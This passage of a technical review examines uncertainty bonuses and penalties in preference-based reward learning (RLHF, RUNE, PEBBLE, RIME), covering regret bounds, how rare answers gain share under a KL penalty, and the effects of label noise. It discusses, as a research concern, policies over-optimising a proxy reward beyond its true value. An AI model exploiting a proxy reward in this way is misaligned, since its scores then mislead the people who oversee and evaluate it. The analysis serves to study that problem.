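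Li and Yan solve this by comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and using the current policy for calibration. The bonus then favours answers whose value relative to the latest policy is uncertain, and the next comparison measures roughly that difference. For small β, the average loss over T rounds shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√T, without the exponential factor. The proof covers only a bandit with a finite number of answers and no prompts, and Li and Yan did not test the method on a language model.

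Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove a stronger result for a bonus that measures uncertainty explicitly. An f-divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model by averaging a convex function f of the ratio π/π_ref. The usual KL divergence is the case f(z) = z log z. Their bonus is large for a pair of answers if two possible reward functions nearly agree on all past comparisons but disagree about this pair. Like Li and Yan, they compare answers from the current and previous policies.

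The total loss then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. The loss in each round is proportional to the square of the reward error, which shrinks quickly as labels accumulate. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among a finite set of candidates, which may not hold for real reward models.

Wu and colleagues also propose a method without a bonus, which mainly samples the answers whose probability would change most if their estimated reward were slightly wrong. In simulations with ten possible answers, it did better than the bonus. Sampling from the current policy with no bonus was also competitive, which they attribute to the policy's randomness. A policy with a KL penalty always keeps some variety in its answers, so a bonus may help it less than it helps an optimiser that returns a single best input.

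### Policies that move before the labels arrive

Under the standard KL penalty, even a modest bonus can have a large effect, because the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales. Suppose one type of answer makes up 0.1% of the reference model's output and has the same mean score as all other answers, but the ensemble's disagreement σ is 0.5 for this type and zero for the rest. With β = 0.1 and a bonus of κσ, where κ = 1, this type makes up about 13% of the optimised policy's output. Once labels have reduced σ to 0.1, its share is about 0.27%.

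| State of the labels | With penalty | Neither | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels yet | 0.0007% | 0.1% | 12.9% |
| Labels show it is worse by 0.5 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.002% |
| Labels show it is better by 0.5 | 5.2% | 12.9% | 28.8% |

With the bonus, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 129 of this type, so labelling them would soon establish the type's value. With the penalty, the type would appear about once in 150,000 answers, and training might never reveal that it is good. But with the bonus, the policy keeps producing this type at the 12.9% rate in the first row until people label the answers, even if nobody ever does.

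The size of this effect depends heavily on the choice of divergence. Wu and colleagues consider a penalty with f(z) = z log z + (z − 1)², which rises much faster when the policy writes an answer far more often than the reference model does. Under this penalty, the same bonus would make the rare answer about three times as common, instead of about 150 times.

A bonus fades as labels accumulate only if its calculation depends on them. In RUNE, σ depends on the labels, but its multiplier κₜ depends on the number of training steps. The multiplier can therefore vanish before the labels the bonus was meant to attract arrive, if labelling is slow, or stay high for some time after labelling stops, if it stops early. In Liang and colleagues' runs with smaller budgets, labelling stopped earlier and the bonus still helped, though it was small to begin with and had shrunk by the end of training.

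In VPO, the bonus loses relative weight as labels accumulate, because ℓ is a sum over all labels and J* is not. If no labels arrive, the bonus keeps its full weight. The General Exploratory Bonus depends on the reference model's probabilities, so it can keep pushing the policy away from common answers even after people have judged them thoroughly.

A bonus based on ensemble disagreement also helps only if σ is high for answers worth labelling. Afrin and Shihab note that in Gleave and Irving's experiments, choosing comparisons by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. If the same ensemble supplied a bonus, the policy would move towards answers with high σ, which would lower quality somewhat, and the resulting labels might be no more useful than labels for randomly chosen comparisons.

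### Mistaken labels

Label errors make the bonus fade more slowly. If a labeller picks the wrong answer with probability ε, each label on a close pair carries only (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a correct one. That is 64% at an error rate of 10% and 16% at 30%, so at 30% the same reduction in uncertainty takes about six times as many labels. RUNE's reward models are also trained on the same labels, so the bonus can fade even when they have all learned the same error.

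*RIME* (2024) directly tests RUNE's bonus with mistaken labels. A program supplied the preferences and reversed some of them at random, at five error rates of up to 30%. The table shows averages over all five rates, with true returns for the three walking and running tasks and success rates for the robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE is RUNE without the bonus.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE's bonus |
|---|---|---|
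| Walker | 692 ± 193 | 584 ± 272 |
| Cheetah | 605 ± 127 | 424 ± 205 |
| Quadruped | 209 ± 107 | 153 ± 131 |
| Press button | 50% ± 30 | 27% ± 19 |
| Sweep object into hole | 19% ± 30 | 15% ± 19 |
| Hammer | 26% ± 32 | 12% ± 19 |

The version with the bonus did worse on all six tasks, although the spreads are large and partly reflect the different error rates. On the sweeping task, which appears in both studies, the bonus helped with correct labels but not with mistaken ones. The harm may not be specific to bonuses, since two other methods designed to learn from fewer labels also did worse than PEBBLE on every task. *RIME* concludes that such methods rely too heavily on each label being right.

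Methods without a bonus are sensitive to label errors too. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, found that PEBBLE and PrefPPO often performed poorly when the teacher made mistakes. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the performance of existing methods fell by as much as 73% on some datasets as the error rate rose to 20%. Real error rates can be higher. In *RIME*, five students without robotics training judged a simulated robot's backflips, and nearly 40% of their choices contradicted an expert-designed reward.

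*RIME*'s own method ignores labels that are unlikely under the reward model and reverses those with a probability below 0.1%. It clearly beat PEBBLE on five tasks and matched it on the sixth. Combining this filter with an uncertainty bonus could be risky, however, because the filter cannot distinguish a mistaken label from a correct one that exposes a confident overestimate. It could then discard or reverse the label that would have corrected the proxy.

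### Measurements of the gap between proxy and true reward

Liang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a bonus limits over-optimisation, because they measured both the trained robots' true performance and the distance between the learned and true rewards. But they computed that distance on random behaviour, so it doesn't show how far the proxy overrated the trained policy.

The language-model experiments mostly report win rates, benchmark scores and accuracy. These can show that a policy got worse, as DPO did on the science questions, but not whether the proxy's score was still rising. The results from Li and Yan and from Wu and colleagues concern regret, which measures the loss in true value, not the size of the proxy's error.

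Several of these studies compare a bonus with no bonus, but none of those comparisons includes a version that subtracts the same uncertainty. Mei and colleagues test the bonus with live labels and the penalty on a fixed dataset, so the two results cannot be compared. Coste and colleagues' experiment already has an ensemble, a gold reward model and a disagreement penalty. Repeating it with the sign of the penalty reversed, both with and without new labels during training, would provide the missing comparison.
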